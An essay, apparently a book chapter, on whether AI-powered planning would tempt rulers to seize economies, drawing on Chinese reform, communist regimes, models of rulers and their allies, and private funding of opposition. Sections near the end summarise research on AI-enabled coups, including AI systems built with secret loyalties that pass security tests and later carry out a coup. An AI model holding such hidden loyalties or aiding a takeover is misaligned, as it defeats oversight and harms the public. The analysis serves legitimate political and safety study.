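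The political scientist Susan Shirk emphasises the role of the top leaders. The party leadership appoints provincial officials, but those officials also sit on the Central Committee, the body of about 200 people that formally elects the leadership. Deng therefore needed their support, and he won it by letting provinces keep part of the revenue they raised. The early "experiments", such as the special economic zones, came with tax breaks and other favours that made them likely to succeed, and sceptical provinces then asked for the same treatment. In terms of the earlier model, Deng was lowering *C*, the political cost of changing the system.

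According to Naughton, the first important step was that leaders dropped the old plan, which freed money and materials for farms and consumer goods. Imai's (1996) review of Naughton's *Growing Out of the Plan* describes what followed. Rural factories began making consumer goods, for which the state had set high prices, and took customers from state firms. The state relied on those firms' profits for revenue, so it pressed them to compete and gave their managers more freedom to do so. Each step created a reason for the next, without a blueprint. By 1984, though, some planners saw where this was heading. In *Phasing Out The Planned Economy*, Naughton recalls officials who allocated materials telling him that they meant to fix the size of the plan and let the market outgrow it. If the plan initially covers all of a factory's 100 tonnes of steel, and output grows by 10 per cent a year while the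 quota stays fixed, the plan covers only 39 per cent after ten years. The government abolished the material plan in 1993, and hardly anyone noticed.

These accounts disagree most over whether Beijing was leading or following. On farming, Coase and Wang are more convincing, since the party insisted on keeping collective ownership in its communiqué of December 1978. But peasants breaking the rules can't be the whole explanation, because they had done it before. In 1961, after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, most villages in Anhui province divided their land among households. Xu's chapter puts the deaths in that famine at 30 million. Mao stopped the experiment in 1962 even though the losses from collective farming were plain. Zhao (2020), in *Pluralism powered China's rural reform*, argues more generally that China has often had reformers but rarely the political conditions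 for them to succeed.

### What was wrong with the communes?

Chinese farm output rose fast after 1978, although planners had not become any better at calculating. This suggests that poor calculation was not the main reason planning had failed in farming, and that better computers might not have saved the communes.

In a commune, a team leader gave each worker points for days worked, with more points for workers whom the team rated as skilled or strong. At the end of the year the team divided its income by the total number of points, so a peasant who worked harder shared the benefit with the rest of the team. Under the "household responsibility system", a family contracted to deliver a quota and could keep or sell the rest. More than 90 per cent of farm families worked this way by the end of 1983. Output rose, but the state had also raised the prices it paid farmers, so either change could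 explain the increase.

McMillan, Whalley and Zhu (1987), in *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes on Chinese Agricultural Productivity*, separated the two with a simple model. A peasant's income is

*y* = β*pq* + *c*,

where *q* is what the peasant produces, *p* is its price, β (beta) is the share of the value of extra output that the peasant keeps, and *c* is a fixed payment or, when negative, a fixed quota. Peasants weigh extra income against extra effort. Only β times *p* affects that choice, so doubling the share has the same effect as doubling the price.

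This let them estimate β, which nobody had recorded. Between 1978 and 1979, farm prices rose by 22 per cent relative to industrial prices while the communes hardly changed, and productivity (output relative to land, labour and other inputs) rose by about 4 per cent. If peasants had kept responding to prices at that rate, the full 43 per cent price rise up to 1984 would have raised productivity by about 7 per cent. It rose by 37 per cent. McMillan and colleagues attributed the remaining gain, about 28 per cent, to the new contracts. For the contracts to have had that large an effect, β must have been about 0.3 in 1978, as if a peasant who grew an extra yuan's worth of rice had kept 30 fen. The published version, *The Impact of China's Economic Reforms on Agricultural Productivity Growth* (1989), attributes a little over three quarters of the productivity gain to the contracts.

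The estimate of the contracts' share of the gain depends heavily on that one year of price rises. The share fell to 40 per cent when they assumed that peasants respond more strongly to rewards. The method also counts as "incentives" everything else that improved productivity, including better seeds and the freedom to plant whatever suited the soil.

The economist Justin Lin compared provinces instead. They switched to household farming at different speeds between 1980 and 1983, so he checked whether output rose more where more families had switched. National price rises affected every province, so they can't explain such differences. Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, found that the end of collective farming accounted for about half of the growth in farm output from 1978 to 1984. Higher state prices also helped, mostly because farmers bought more inputs, and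 other market reforms added very little. The two results are closer than they look. Three quarters of the productivity gain is only about 40 per cent of the growth in output, because farmers also used more fertilizer and machinery.

*Role of Inputs, Institutions, and Technical Innovations in Stimulating Growth in Chinese Agriculture*, a later paper by Fan and Pardey, added a measure of agricultural research and concluded that earlier studies had overstated the direct effect of the reforms, though it remained significant. Hybrid rice, one product of such research, had been spreading since 1976. Still, two quite different methods both indicate that changing who kept the crop raised output a great deal within six years.

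A computer that gave the commune a perfect planting schedule would have left β at 0.3. It could have captured part of the gain from planting the right crops, which the studies can't separate from the gain from harder work, but peasants would have had no more reason to weed carefully. AI that monitored each worker could do more. The points system failed partly because a team leader couldn't see how well each person worked, and cameras and sensors might let a commune pay for actual effort, raising β without giving anyone land. Robots that replaced the workers would remove the problem of effort altogether. The Chinese experience is therefore evidence against computation as a cure, but it leaves open whether AI that monitors or replaces workers would succeed.

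### North Korea and Cuba

Heavy losses are not always enough to make rulers free the economy. North Korea did not reform in the 1990s, even though Soviet aid stopped, harvests failed and several hundred thousand people starved, perhaps many more. Families survived by trading in illegal markets. The government tolerated these markets and gave them legal status in 2002, but in 2009 it replaced the currency and limited how much old money people could exchange, which destroyed many traders' savings. Prices soared, and within months officials had to let the markets reopen. Kim Jong Un gave farms and firms more freedom after 2011, then tightened control over trade and grain sales again from about 2020. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean income per head in 2024 was about a thirtieth of the South's.

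Fidel Castro closed Cuba's free farmers' markets in 1986, the year Vietnam began its reform, complaining that middlemen were getting rich. Cuban output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993, after Soviet support ended, and Castro reopened the markets and allowed some self-employment. He restricted both again once Venezuelan oil had eased the crisis. His brother Raúl allowed much more private work from 2010, and since 2021 Cubans have been able to form companies with up to 100 employees. The government restricted private wholesalers in late 2024, although by its own figures the economy had shrunk by 11 per cent in five years.

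The table sets these cases beside the others. The codings are rough, and nobody should treat eight hand-picked cases as a statistical test.

| | Acute shortage of food or money | New leader | People widely breaking the rules | Lasting turn to markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1921 | Yes | No | Yes | No, Stalin reversed it |
| China, 1961 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hungary, 1968 | No | No | No | Partly |
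| China, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not before the regime fell |
| North Korea, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cuba, 1990s | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Slow growth alone explains little about when communist regimes turned to markets. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1960s, but its leaders waited until 1987. Shortages of food or money explain when most governments began making concessions to markets, and why some reversed them when the pressure eased.

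A change of leader matters because a new ruler may weigh the losses differently. Gregory and Zhou point out that Deng and Gorbachev both followed leaders who hated reform, and that Deng's generation had recent, personal experience of Mao's excesses. Kim Jong Il was also a new leader in 1994, but his claim to rule rested on being his father's son, so he had much less to gain by repudiating the past.

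Fear of rivals pushed China toward markets and North Korea away from them. Chinese leaders who travelled abroad in 1978 saw how far behind China was. According to Xu, the leadership concluded after the Soviet Union collapsed that the party needed growth to survive. North Korea's rulers have a richer Korean state next door. If trade and travel let North Koreans see how the South lives, they might want to join it, as East Germans joined West Germany in 1990. Freeing the economy would raise output, but it could also shorten the ruler's time in power, and in the earlier model a small fall in *q* outweighs a large gain in output. Help from China made it easier for North Korea to bear the losses from not freeing its economy, and help from Venezuela did the same for Cuba.

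### Would rulers have kept a plan that worked?

Suppose planning had matched market output in each of these countries. Kádár would almost certainly have skipped the 1968 reform, because he wanted it for better goods and exports, and his party took back some of the freedom as soon as it became inconvenient. The Chinese and Vietnamese parties would probably have kept collective farming. Both had defended it for years, and fewer peasants would have risked prison to leave the communes if communes had paid as well as family plots. Lenin called his reform a retreat, and he would have needed private merchants less if he had had enough factory goods to trade for grain. But his case is less clear, because war had done much of the damage and the rebels also wanted political freedoms. Gorbachev might have left the economy alone but still loosened censorship and held elections, which he valued partly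 for their own sake.

The efficiency penalty restrained rulers in at least three of these five cases, and probably in four. That is a serious problem for the view that rulers who want control take it regardless of the penalty. But the penalty restrained rulers only when it affected them personally, and Mao in 1962 and the Kims in the 1990s could let other people bear it.

The communist reforms don't show, though, that a ruler with a working plan would abolish an existing market. The reformers had already dispossessed the owners, often decades earlier, and were deciding whether to keep control they had fought hard to win. A ruler starting from a market economy would still have to defeat the people who own it.

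### China's partial return to state direction

By around 2000, Chinese planners had largely given up on planning. They had forecast that the economy would grow by about a third between 1990 and 1995, but it grew by 76 per cent. Naughton writes that they increasingly saw their job as not interfering. The state has since taken back some of its role, and Xu dates a wider political reversal to 2012, the year Xi Jinping became party leader. In Xu's view, private business and the limited pluralism it brought had begun to erode the party's control, and powerful people in the party would not accept that. Xu adds that competition between regions had stopped working well, because officials who pursued only growth neglected pollution, corruption and the anger of people whose homes they demolished.

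Xi's government steers firms through credit, subsidies and pressure on their owners, but it has not brought back output orders for the whole economy. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that support for favoured industries costs about 4 per cent of GDP a year, and that it misdirects resources, lowering productivity by about 1.2 per cent. Local governments subsidized so many makers of electric cars and solar panels that in 2025 Beijing began telling companies to stop their price wars. The plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, gives priority to advanced manufacturing and technological self-reliance but leaves most firms to decide what to produce.

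To reassure private investors, the legislature passed a law to protect private business. The law, which took effect in May 2025, also requires private firms to develop under the party's leadership. Private investment still fell by 6.4 per cent that year, partly because of the slump in property.

Xi's government spends 4 per cent of GDP in ways that lower productivity, but it also tries to reassure entrepreneurs. Xi appears to accept a modest loss of output for more control over technology and finance, and to stop well short of the loss that full planning has brought before. Some Chinese businesspeople have wondered whether planning will always cause such a loss, and in 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted that big data would finally make a planned economy possible. If Ma was right, Xi would have less reason than Deng had to hold back from full planning, but he would also face a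 private sector that produces more than half of China's output, which Deng did not.

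## Would a ruler's own allies allow it?

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own governments or armed forces removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died in office or stepped down under their own rules. It also doesn't show what the plotters wanted, and some of them acted only because crowds were already in the streets. But a ruler who plans to take over private firms has good reason to worry about colleagues, many of whom own firms or get their income from them.

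### Why rulers share the wealth

In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that in most states in history no single person has controlled all the armed men. Several powerful people each had followers who would fight for them. They kept the peace by giving one another privileges, such as land, a trade monopoly or a bank licence, and shutting everyone else out. The rents from these privileges shrink if fighting breaks out.

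Suppose two generals each collect 50 a year from their monopolies, and a war between them would cut the total to 60. If each has an even chance of winning the whole 60, each can expect 30 from fighting, so both prefer peace. If one of them gets better weapons and a 90 per cent chance of winning, he can expect 54 from fighting, and the other general has to hand over some of his income to prevent a war. If a ruler seizes an ally's monopoly without first weakening the ally, the ally no longer has a reason to keep the peace.

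Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer studied a bargain of this kind in *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003). Porfirio Díaz took power in Mexico in 1876, after half a century of coups, and needed investors who had good reason to distrust Mexican governments. Mexico had no independent courts to reassure them, so he protected a few selected investors and let powerful politicians share their profits. The largest bank, Banamex, lent the government money in return for privileges that other banks lacked. Its board included the president of Congress, Díaz's chief of staff and the finance minister's brother, so Díaz would have hurt them too if he had seized the bank's assets. Haber and his colleagues call this arrangement "vertical political integration".

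The review essay *It's Not Personal, It's Strictly Business* describes research into why political instability did not bring economic stagnation to Mexico. Revolution broke out in 1910 and drove Díaz into exile the next year. Yet apart from 1914 to 1917, the turmoil had little effect on the size, ownership or productivity growth of Mexican manufacturing. Manufacturers rebuilt their coalition with the new governments, this time with labour unions as the partners who would suffer if the state acted against the factories. Olson's theory explains part of this more simply, since every faction needed something to tax. But it doesn't explain why investors trusted governments that might not last the year. The coalition explains that trust, because it included partners who could punish a government.

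### Why allies must be able to punish a ruler

A ruler's allies face the same problem as investors. Before a battle or a coup, he promises them a share of the proceeds, but once he has won he may not need them. The economist Roger Myerson modelled this problem and concluded that a ruler gains by letting his supporters threaten him.

In the model of Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, a ruler collects an income *R* each year and pays *n* captains *y* each to fight for him. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the ruler beats each one with probability *p*. If he discounts future income at a rate δ, his position is worth

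(*R* − *ny*) / (δ + λ − λ*p*).

An example with invented numbers shows why the ruler is tempted to cheat. Suppose *R* is 100, a challenger with ten captains arrives every five years on average, and the ruler's chance of winning equals his share of all the captains in the battle. The ruler discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. He has ten captains of his own, and each needs 3.5 a year to make the risk of fighting worthwhile.

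| What the ruler does | Value of his position |
|---|---|
| Pays all ten captains | 433 |
| Secretly stops paying four, and only those four leave | 451 |
| Stops paying anyone, and all ten leave | 400 |

If the captains never meet, the ruler does best to cheat four of the ten. The captains can work this out too, so they won't believe a promise to pay them all. If they meet regularly at his court, they notice when one of them loses his pay, and they may all desert. Cheating even one captain then reduces the value of the ruler's position from 433 to 400, so he pays everyone, and they can trust him. Myerson proves that whenever an absolute ruler can credibly keep some captains, he would be better off with a larger force than he can credibly keep. The court therefore helps the ruler as well as the courtiers, because it lets him make credible promises to a larger force.

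Boix and Svolik (2013) asked when such a threat stops working. In their model, a dictator governs partly in secret, so his allies can't be sure whether he is taking more than his share. They may rebel over a misunderstanding, or notice a real power grab too late. Councils, parties and legislatures help by giving the allies regular information, but the allies must still be able to win a rebellion. If the dictator gains enough power, a council may keep meeting but can no longer restrain him.

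In *Accessing the State*, Meng reaches the related conclusion that institutions restrain an autocrat only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. Unlike a member of a powerless parliament, a minister who commands troops can resist the ruler. The political scientist Paine adds that sharing power like this makes a challenge to the ruler more dangerous, which gives rulers a reason not to do it. A ruler may therefore prefer weak allies to strong ones, even if the weak ones trust him less.

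The threat of rebellion by a ruler's allies is part of *C*, the cost of taking over the economy that remains even if AI makes planning as productive as a market. In Peru, General Juan Velasco took power with the army's support in 1968 and nationalized oil, mining and fishmeal companies. In 1975 other officers replaced him with his prime minister, who began to reverse his policies. Velasco was ill and the economy was in trouble, so the seizures were not the only cause. But the case shows that officers can support nationalization for years and still remove the ruler who carries it out.

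### How Stalin escaped his allies

Stalin defeated his rivals before he took over the economy. The party expelled Leon Trotsky and Grigory Zinoviev in 1927 and removed Bukharin in 1929, just as collectivization was speeding up. By the mid-1930s, the state had full ownership of the economy, as Gregory describes.

We would expect this order of events if allies had been holding Stalin back, but it isn't conclusive. The quarrel with Bukharin was about grain, so the struggle for power was also a struggle over economic policy. Most of Stalin's colleagues wanted rapid industrialization themselves. They helped him concentrate power for a purpose they shared, and then could not take that power back. Khrushchev later revealed that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected to the Central Committee in 1934 were arrested and shot.

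Even so, Stalin's government bought loyalty as well as using terror. In *Commissars and cars*, Lazarev and Gregory (2003) studied how it handed out cars and trucks in 1933, a relatively calm year between collectivization and the Great Purge. Ministries received most vehicles through quarterly plans. But anyone could write to the government to ask for vehicles, and a three-person commission chaired by Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government, decided who got them. Of the 557 usable civilian requests in the archives, about 70 per cent were refused, 14 per cent were granted in full and the rest were granted in part.

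Lazarev and Gregory compared two explanations for how Molotov's commission allocated vehicles. If it wanted output, it should have favoured important industries, requests that planners supported and petitioners who explained how trucks would help them meet the plan. If it wanted loyalty, it should have favoured the party, the police, famous people and anyone with friends at the top. The second explanation fits far better. Celebrities did well, as did petitioners with a top leader's support and those who signed in their own name instead of their organization's. The party asked for 3 per cent of the vehicles requested and received 12.5 per cent of those the commission gave out. Timber and small-scale industry asked for 10.4 per cent and received 2.7 per cent.

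Economic arguments did not help and may even have hurt. Most of them never reached the commission, because the adviser who sorted the letters usually noted only the name, the number of vehicles and sometimes the intended use. Promising loyalty to socialism did not help either, perhaps because people inside the circle did not need to. Lazarev and Gregory think the commission avoided fixed rules on purpose, because if the rules had entitled people to trucks, they would not have seen the trucks as gifts or felt grateful for them.

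The study covers only one scarce good in one year, and the requests it examines were a minority of all vehicle allocations (just over 30 per cent by 1940). Its statistical model explains refusals better than successes, which looked partly random. The study also can't show that the gifts made recipients more loyal, because nobody recorded their loyalty, and some of the favours may have been ordinary corruption.

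If the interpretation is right, however, AI won't remove all of the efficiency penalty while a ruler still has to reward people for their loyalty. A planning system could have shown Molotov which factory would use a truck best, but he would have had to ignore it to reward a friend. The more often a ruler overrides the plan in this way, the more output he loses, however good the computer is.

Control over goods was also less complete than it looked from Moscow. Powerful ministers seldom petitioned Molotov because they kept their own reserves of vehicles. In an earlier article, *The wheels of a command economy*, Lazarev and Gregory found that wholesalers ignored planning instructions and kept vehicles or sent them to other customers. Stalin had got rid of private owners, but he now depended on officials who controlled the goods in practice.

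China is a more recent case of a leader freeing himself from his colleagues. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that its government has removed restrictions on the paramount leader's power. In 2018 the legislature abolished the president's two-term limit, and in October 2025 the party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Outsiders can't tell how secure Xi feels, but if he has little to fear from his allies, something else must be keeping him from imposing full planning, and the resulting loss of output is an obvious candidate.

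### Officials who gain from a takeover

Some of a ruler's allies may gain when the state takes over firms, because running one can be lucrative for an officer on a modest salary. In November 2017 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, put a National Guard general with no experience of the industry in charge of the state oil company. Oil output fell by more than half in the next two years, partly because of American sanctions, but the armed forces stayed loyal to Maduro.

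A ruler can use such jobs to turn some allies against others. Suppose private firms earn 100 a year, of which the ruler takes 40 in tax and the owners keep 60. He then seizes the firms and appoints officers to run them. Profits drop to 70, of which he gives the officers 20 and keeps 50. The country is poorer and the owners lose their 60, but the ruler and the officers are better off. Whether he succeeds depends on who has more power to remove him, the owners or the officers.

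Khrushchev depended on the support of regional officials, even though the Soviet Union had no private owners left. In 1957 he abolished most industrial ministries in Moscow and gave their factories to about a hundred regional councils. Most of the party's ruling committee, including Molotov, tried to dismiss him that June. He appealed to the larger Central Committee, which was full of regional officials who had just gained control of the factories, and it kept him in office. In 1962 he split the regional party organizations in two, which took away half the power of many of the same officials. By 1964 he had lost their support, and the Central Committee removed him. Bad harvests and the Cuban missile crisis had also damaged him. His successors soon restored the ministries.

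AI could make it harder to buy allies in this way. If AI runs the seized firms as well as their owners did, profits stay at 100, but the officers no longer have any work to do there. The ruler could still promise them 20 a year and easily afford it, but they would have reason to doubt that he would keep paying people he didn't need.

### Could AI replace the allies?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a ruler's need for allies altogether. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed human experts could do these jobs and obey one person. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where drones and robots might take orders from a head of state who didn't need to persuade any officers. Davidson and his colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous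 weapons, but think competition with other armies could lead them to adopt such weapons too quickly. A ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him seize power.

Myerson observes that in his model, an absolute ruler who could replace any captain at no cost would have no incentive to pay any of them. Suppose the ruler in the earlier example gets machines that fight as well as his ten captains and cost almost nothing. He keeps all 100 of his income, and his position is worth 667 instead of 433. The captains lose everything he used to pay them.

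The ruler's allies therefore have a strong reason to stop him from getting the machines, and at the start they still have the power to do it. Generals decide which weapons to buy and how to test them, and an interior minister can insist that the ministry control police systems. They could refuse to accept any system that the ruler alone controls. If he tries to buy their consent, they will want something he can't take back, such as wealth abroad or command of some of the machines. A general who commands his own machines can still punish the ruler, so the ruler would remain under the restraint that AI was supposed to remove.

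The allies may nevertheless fail to act in time. The ruler can replace them gradually, beginning with clerks, then the staff who watch for disloyalty, then a few army units, so that no officer ever loses enough at one stage to risk his life in a plot. As with the ruler who secretly cheats four of his captains, the allies have to learn of each replacement and respond together. AI surveillance would make it more dangerous for them to meet. A threat from a foreign army might also persuade them to accept systems they distrust. Stalin's colleagues went along with his rise partly because they thought he was serving their aims, and most of the Central Committee of 1934 died before they could correct that mistake.

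### The people who build the AI

A ruler who replaced his officers with AI would depend on whoever trained it. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. They treat this as a danger to the public, but it endangers a dictator just as much. He can judge a general by his record, family and friends, but he may have no way to judge a model except to ask the people who made it, or another model they made.

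The ruler would also need engineers to repair the machines, run the data centres and keep chips supplied. There would be fewer of them than the officers and officials they replace, so they could act together more easily. A company that could switch off an army would be a more dangerous ally than any single general. Paine's point about sharing power applies here, because each system the ruler buys gives the company that built it more to threaten him with.

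The ruler might protect himself by buying from several competing builders, so that no single builder controlled all his forces. To make coups harder, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments do this, audit AI for secret loyalties, and limit how officials may use it. But builders who can check one another can also refuse the ruler together, which would put his engineers in a position something like that of the captains in Myerson's court.

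This dependence may not last. AI could eventually design, test and repair its own successors, and a ruler with one system he could trust might use it to inspect the others. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could replace the staff with loyal AI, then order it to build secret loyalties into the next generation without any other human knowing. If the ruler controlled that company himself, he would have no separate builder to fear. Much depends on whether he gets a trustworthy system before the officers, the builders or a rival do.

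### When allies matter more than output

A ruler's allies could block a takeover of the economy if they own much of it, can talk to one another safely and command enough force to remove him. Díaz's partners in Mexico came close to this position. A ruler with allies like these can't seize the main firms, even if AI could run them as well as their owners do, because he depends on those owners to stay in office. He could still seize firms whose owners have no powerful friends, as rulers have often done with foreign oil companies.

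Lost output matters more to a ruler once he has subdued his allies, or can pay the strongest of them with what he takes from the rest. His main fear in taking over the economy is then that the country will become poorer. Xi may be in this position. If so, AI that made central planning work could change his decision, though it would not have changed Díaz's.

The outcome could also depend on whether AI learns to run factories or to fight first. If it learned to run factories before anyone trusted it with weapons, officers and owners could still stop a takeover, and they would know in advance what they stood to lose. If loyal AI soldiers came first, a ruler could seize the firms without waiting for better planning, even if running them by command still reduced their output by a third.

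## Does private wealth sustain political opposition?

Officers and business partners can restrain a ruler from inside the government, and private owners may do so from outside by funding an opposition. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that whoever controls the economy controls the means to all our ends, including political ones. He quoted Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, opposition means "death by slow starvation".

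The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private wealth helps sustain political opposition. People who want to change a government need money, a printer, a hall to meet in and a way to earn a living meanwhile. Under capitalism, Friedman wrote, they only have to persuade a few rich people, and he named heirs to American fortunes who had paid for radical causes. Under socialism they would have to ask officials for the money. Friedman also pointed to Hollywood, where the studios of the 1950s agreed not to hire suspected communists. Blacklisted writers kept selling scripts under false names because producers wanted good scripts cheaply, and one of them won an Oscar. If the state had been the only film producer, they would have had no one else to sell to. Friedman thought private ownership was necessary for political freedom but did not guarantee it, since Fascist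 Italy had private firms too.

Private wealth might sustain political opposition in two ways. Wealthy owners might fund it, and ordinary people might dare to join it if officials can't take away their livelihoods. A ruler could block one without the other, for instance by jailing a few tycoons but leaving shopkeepers alone.

### Who pays for a challenger?

Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, won the election of 1992 with only 36 per cent of the vote, because three rivals from the country's largest ethnic groups divided the rest. In 1997 he won again with 40 per cent. Mwai Kibaki lost to him both times, but in 2002, when Moi had to step down, Kibaki united the opposition and beat Moi's chosen successor. He had no strong party and a poor reputation among activists, but Leonardo Arriola explains in *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa* that Kibaki's advisers raised money from Kenyan businesspeople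 and used it to pay politicians from other ethnic groups for their endorsements.

Kibaki had to pay in advance because the other politicians, like the captains in Myerson's model, couldn't rely on a promise of rewards after a victory. Presidents can buy such endorsements with public money. Their challengers have to turn to business, because most voters in poor countries can't afford to donate, as Arriola (2014) writes in *Financing Africa's democratic opposition*.

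Businesspeople will fund the opposition only if the government can't easily punish them for it. According to Arriola (2018), in *Financial Institutions*, many of Africa's first presidents made sure they could punish such donors. The state owned banks, steered credit to favoured sectors and rationed foreign currency, so a trader who backed an opposition candidate could lose the loan that kept the business going. Arriola calls this a "financial reprisal regime".

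If he is right, opposition politicians should unite more often where business can borrow without the government's approval. Arriola (2013) tested this in *Capital and Opposition in Africa*, using elections for president or prime minister across Africa between 1990 and 2005. He measured the financial independence of business by the number of commercial banks and the amount of credit to private firms. More financial independence made a multi-ethnic opposition coalition significantly more likely. These measures also predicted coalitions more consistently than electoral rules, the quality of democracy or ethnic divisions.

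Opposition parties formed 32 such coalitions in the 85 elections they contested, and these coalitions account for 15 of the period's 27 changes of power. So a coalition won nearly half the time, while power changed hands in fewer than a quarter of the other elections. Part of that difference is probably because politicians are keener to unite against a president who already looks beatable. Even a united opposition would often have lost. In a slightly longer period, Arriola counts 74 contested elections that incumbents won. The three leading challengers together outpolled the incumbent in nine of them and came within ten points in another 22. In the other 43, the incumbent beat their combined vote by more than ten points.

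Cameroon's government had oil revenue and refused to liberalize the banks in the 1990s. Credit to business fell sharply, businesspeople stayed loyal to President Paul Biya, and the opposition stayed divided. Biya, in office since 1982, won an eighth term in October 2025. Kenya's government under Daniel arap Moi was short of cash and had to accept bank reform, after which private credit grew.

But thanks to oil, Biya also had more money than Moi to buy endorsements of his own. Kibaki also benefited when several ministers revolted over Moi's choice of successor. Bank reform was therefore only one reason for the opposition's victory in Kenya. The wider African evidence is more persuasive than these two cases. It supports the claim that owners fund challengers when the ruler doesn't control their credit, which is narrower than Friedman's claim.

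### Rich owners without protection

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and ran Yukos, one of the country's largest oil companies. He funded two liberal parties and a foundation that promoted civil society, and he used a televised meeting with Putin to complain about official corruption. Armed officers arrested him that October. Courts convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, the government gave Yukos tax bills it couldn't pay, and the state company Rosneft acquired its main oilfields. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison before Putin pardoned him. Both liberal parties missed the 5 per cent threshold in the parliamentary election six weeks after his arrest, although they were already weak before he was arrested.

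Great wealth can make an owner easier to frighten. Suppose the owner of a firm worth $10 billion gives an opposition party $10 million. If the gift raises the chance of losing the firm by one percentage point, it adds an expected loss of $100 million, ten times the gift. Ten thousand people giving $1,000 each could raise the same sum, and the state would have to pursue them one by one. Friedman thought it an advantage that a radical has to persuade only a few rich people, but such a small group is also easier for a ruler to intimidate.

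Small donors are safer only while officials can't identify them. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny financed his Anti-Corruption Foundation largely through small donations. After a court declared the foundation extremist in 2021, investigators used bank records to trace people who kept donating, and prosecutors have charged dozens of them, some for giving only a few hundred roubles.

Jack Ma's wealth did not protect him when he criticized regulators, even though he had never financed an opposition and was a member of the Communist Party. He got into trouble for telling a conference in Shanghai in October 2020 that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops. After regulators stopped the share sale of his company Ant, he disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 they fined his other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). In January 2023 he gave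 up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 per cent, though he remained a billionaire.

Ma wasn't trying to fund dissent, so his case is little evidence of whether Chinese owners would do so if they could. The Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai funded it for decades. His newspaper, *Apple Daily*, supported the city's democracy movement and survived a long advertising boycott because he could cover its losses. In June 2021 the authorities froze its accounts under a new national security law. The paper still had money in the bank but couldn't use it to pay its staff, and it closed within a week.

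Wealth has sometimes protected a challenger and allowed him to remove a government, but it can also help the new government entrench itself. Bidzina Ivanishvili returned to Georgia with a fortune he had made in Russia, equal to more than a third of Georgia's annual output. When he founded an opposition party in 2011, the government revoked his citizenship and fined him heavily. It couldn't take most of his money, and his party won the 2012 election. The party has governed ever since and has jailed many of its opponents.

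### Jobs that officials can take away

In 1997 a school director in the former Soviet Union told the political scientist Kelly McMann that his wife had asked him to stay out of politics so that he could feed the family. He had founded a local branch of a political party after 1991, and provincial officials had fired him three times in six years. Other members faced similar harassment at work, and the branch shrank from 100 people to 12. He couldn't find a job beyond the officials' reach, so he and the other leaders closed the branch, even though the party was thriving in other regions.

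In *Economic Autonomy and Democracy*, McMann uses many such accounts to argue that people consider their livelihoods before anything else. Someone may want democracy and have the money and friends to campaign for it, but won't campaign if the government can take away their income. McMann calls the ability to earn a living independently of the state "economic autonomy".

McMann compares two provinces in Russia, Samara and Ulyanovsk, and two in Kyrgyzstan, Osh and Naryn. Provinces in the same country share a constitution and national laws, so these can't explain why people used their political rights more freely in Samara than in Ulyanovsk, and more freely in Osh than in Naryn. McMann argues that they did so because more people in Samara and Osh could make a living from private work. Ulyanovsk's governor, by contrast, kept Soviet-style price controls for much of the 1990s.

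Four provinces are too few to rule out other explanations. A governor who tolerates private business may also tolerate critics, in which case private jobs and political activity would rise together without one causing the other. The activists' stories are better evidence of causation, because they describe officials using dismissal as a punishment and people giving up politics in response. But they can't show how common this was.

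McMann allows that people might weigh the risk to their jobs less carefully before joining a single street protest. The political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld found a difference even in who joined such protests. *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (2017) examines which members of the middle class took part in Russia's mass demonstrations against electoral fraud.

Rosenfeld used the case-control method because an ordinary opinion poll would have included too few protesters to answer this question. Medical researchers use the method to study rare diseases, comparing people who have the disease with the wider population to see what is unusually common among the sick. Rosenfeld compared surveys taken at the demonstrations with detailed population data. If a city has equal numbers of state-employed and private-sector professionals, but a survey of the crowd finds two from the private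 sector for every one from the state, then private-sector professionals were twice as likely to attend, whatever the size of the crowd.

State-employed professionals were significantly less likely to protest than professionals in private firms, even when Rosenfeld compared people with similar political views. *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* estimates that another 90,000 people would have joined the demonstrations if both groups had protested at the same rate. That estimate assumes that state employees stayed away because of their jobs. Some may have been cautious people who chose state jobs for the security, and comparing people with similar political views doesn't rule that out.

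Rosenfeld (2020), in *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, used employment histories from 27 post-communist countries and found that, under autocracy, careers in the state sector reduced support for democracy, especially among middle-class professionals. Fear of dismissal would keep people from protesting without necessarily making them want democracy less. If they do want it less, they may see their careers as tied to the regime. Some may have given interviewers a safe answer, but the result fits Rosenfeld's argument in *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2021) that a growing middle class can support an autocracy if the state employs much of it.

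Livelihoods independent of the state help opposition but aren't always necessary. Poland's Solidarity, which had nearly ten million members at its height, began among state employees. Officials can easily fire one school director, but they can't fire most of a country's industrial workers without stopping production. State employees who can act together may therefore be safer than a private employee acting alone.

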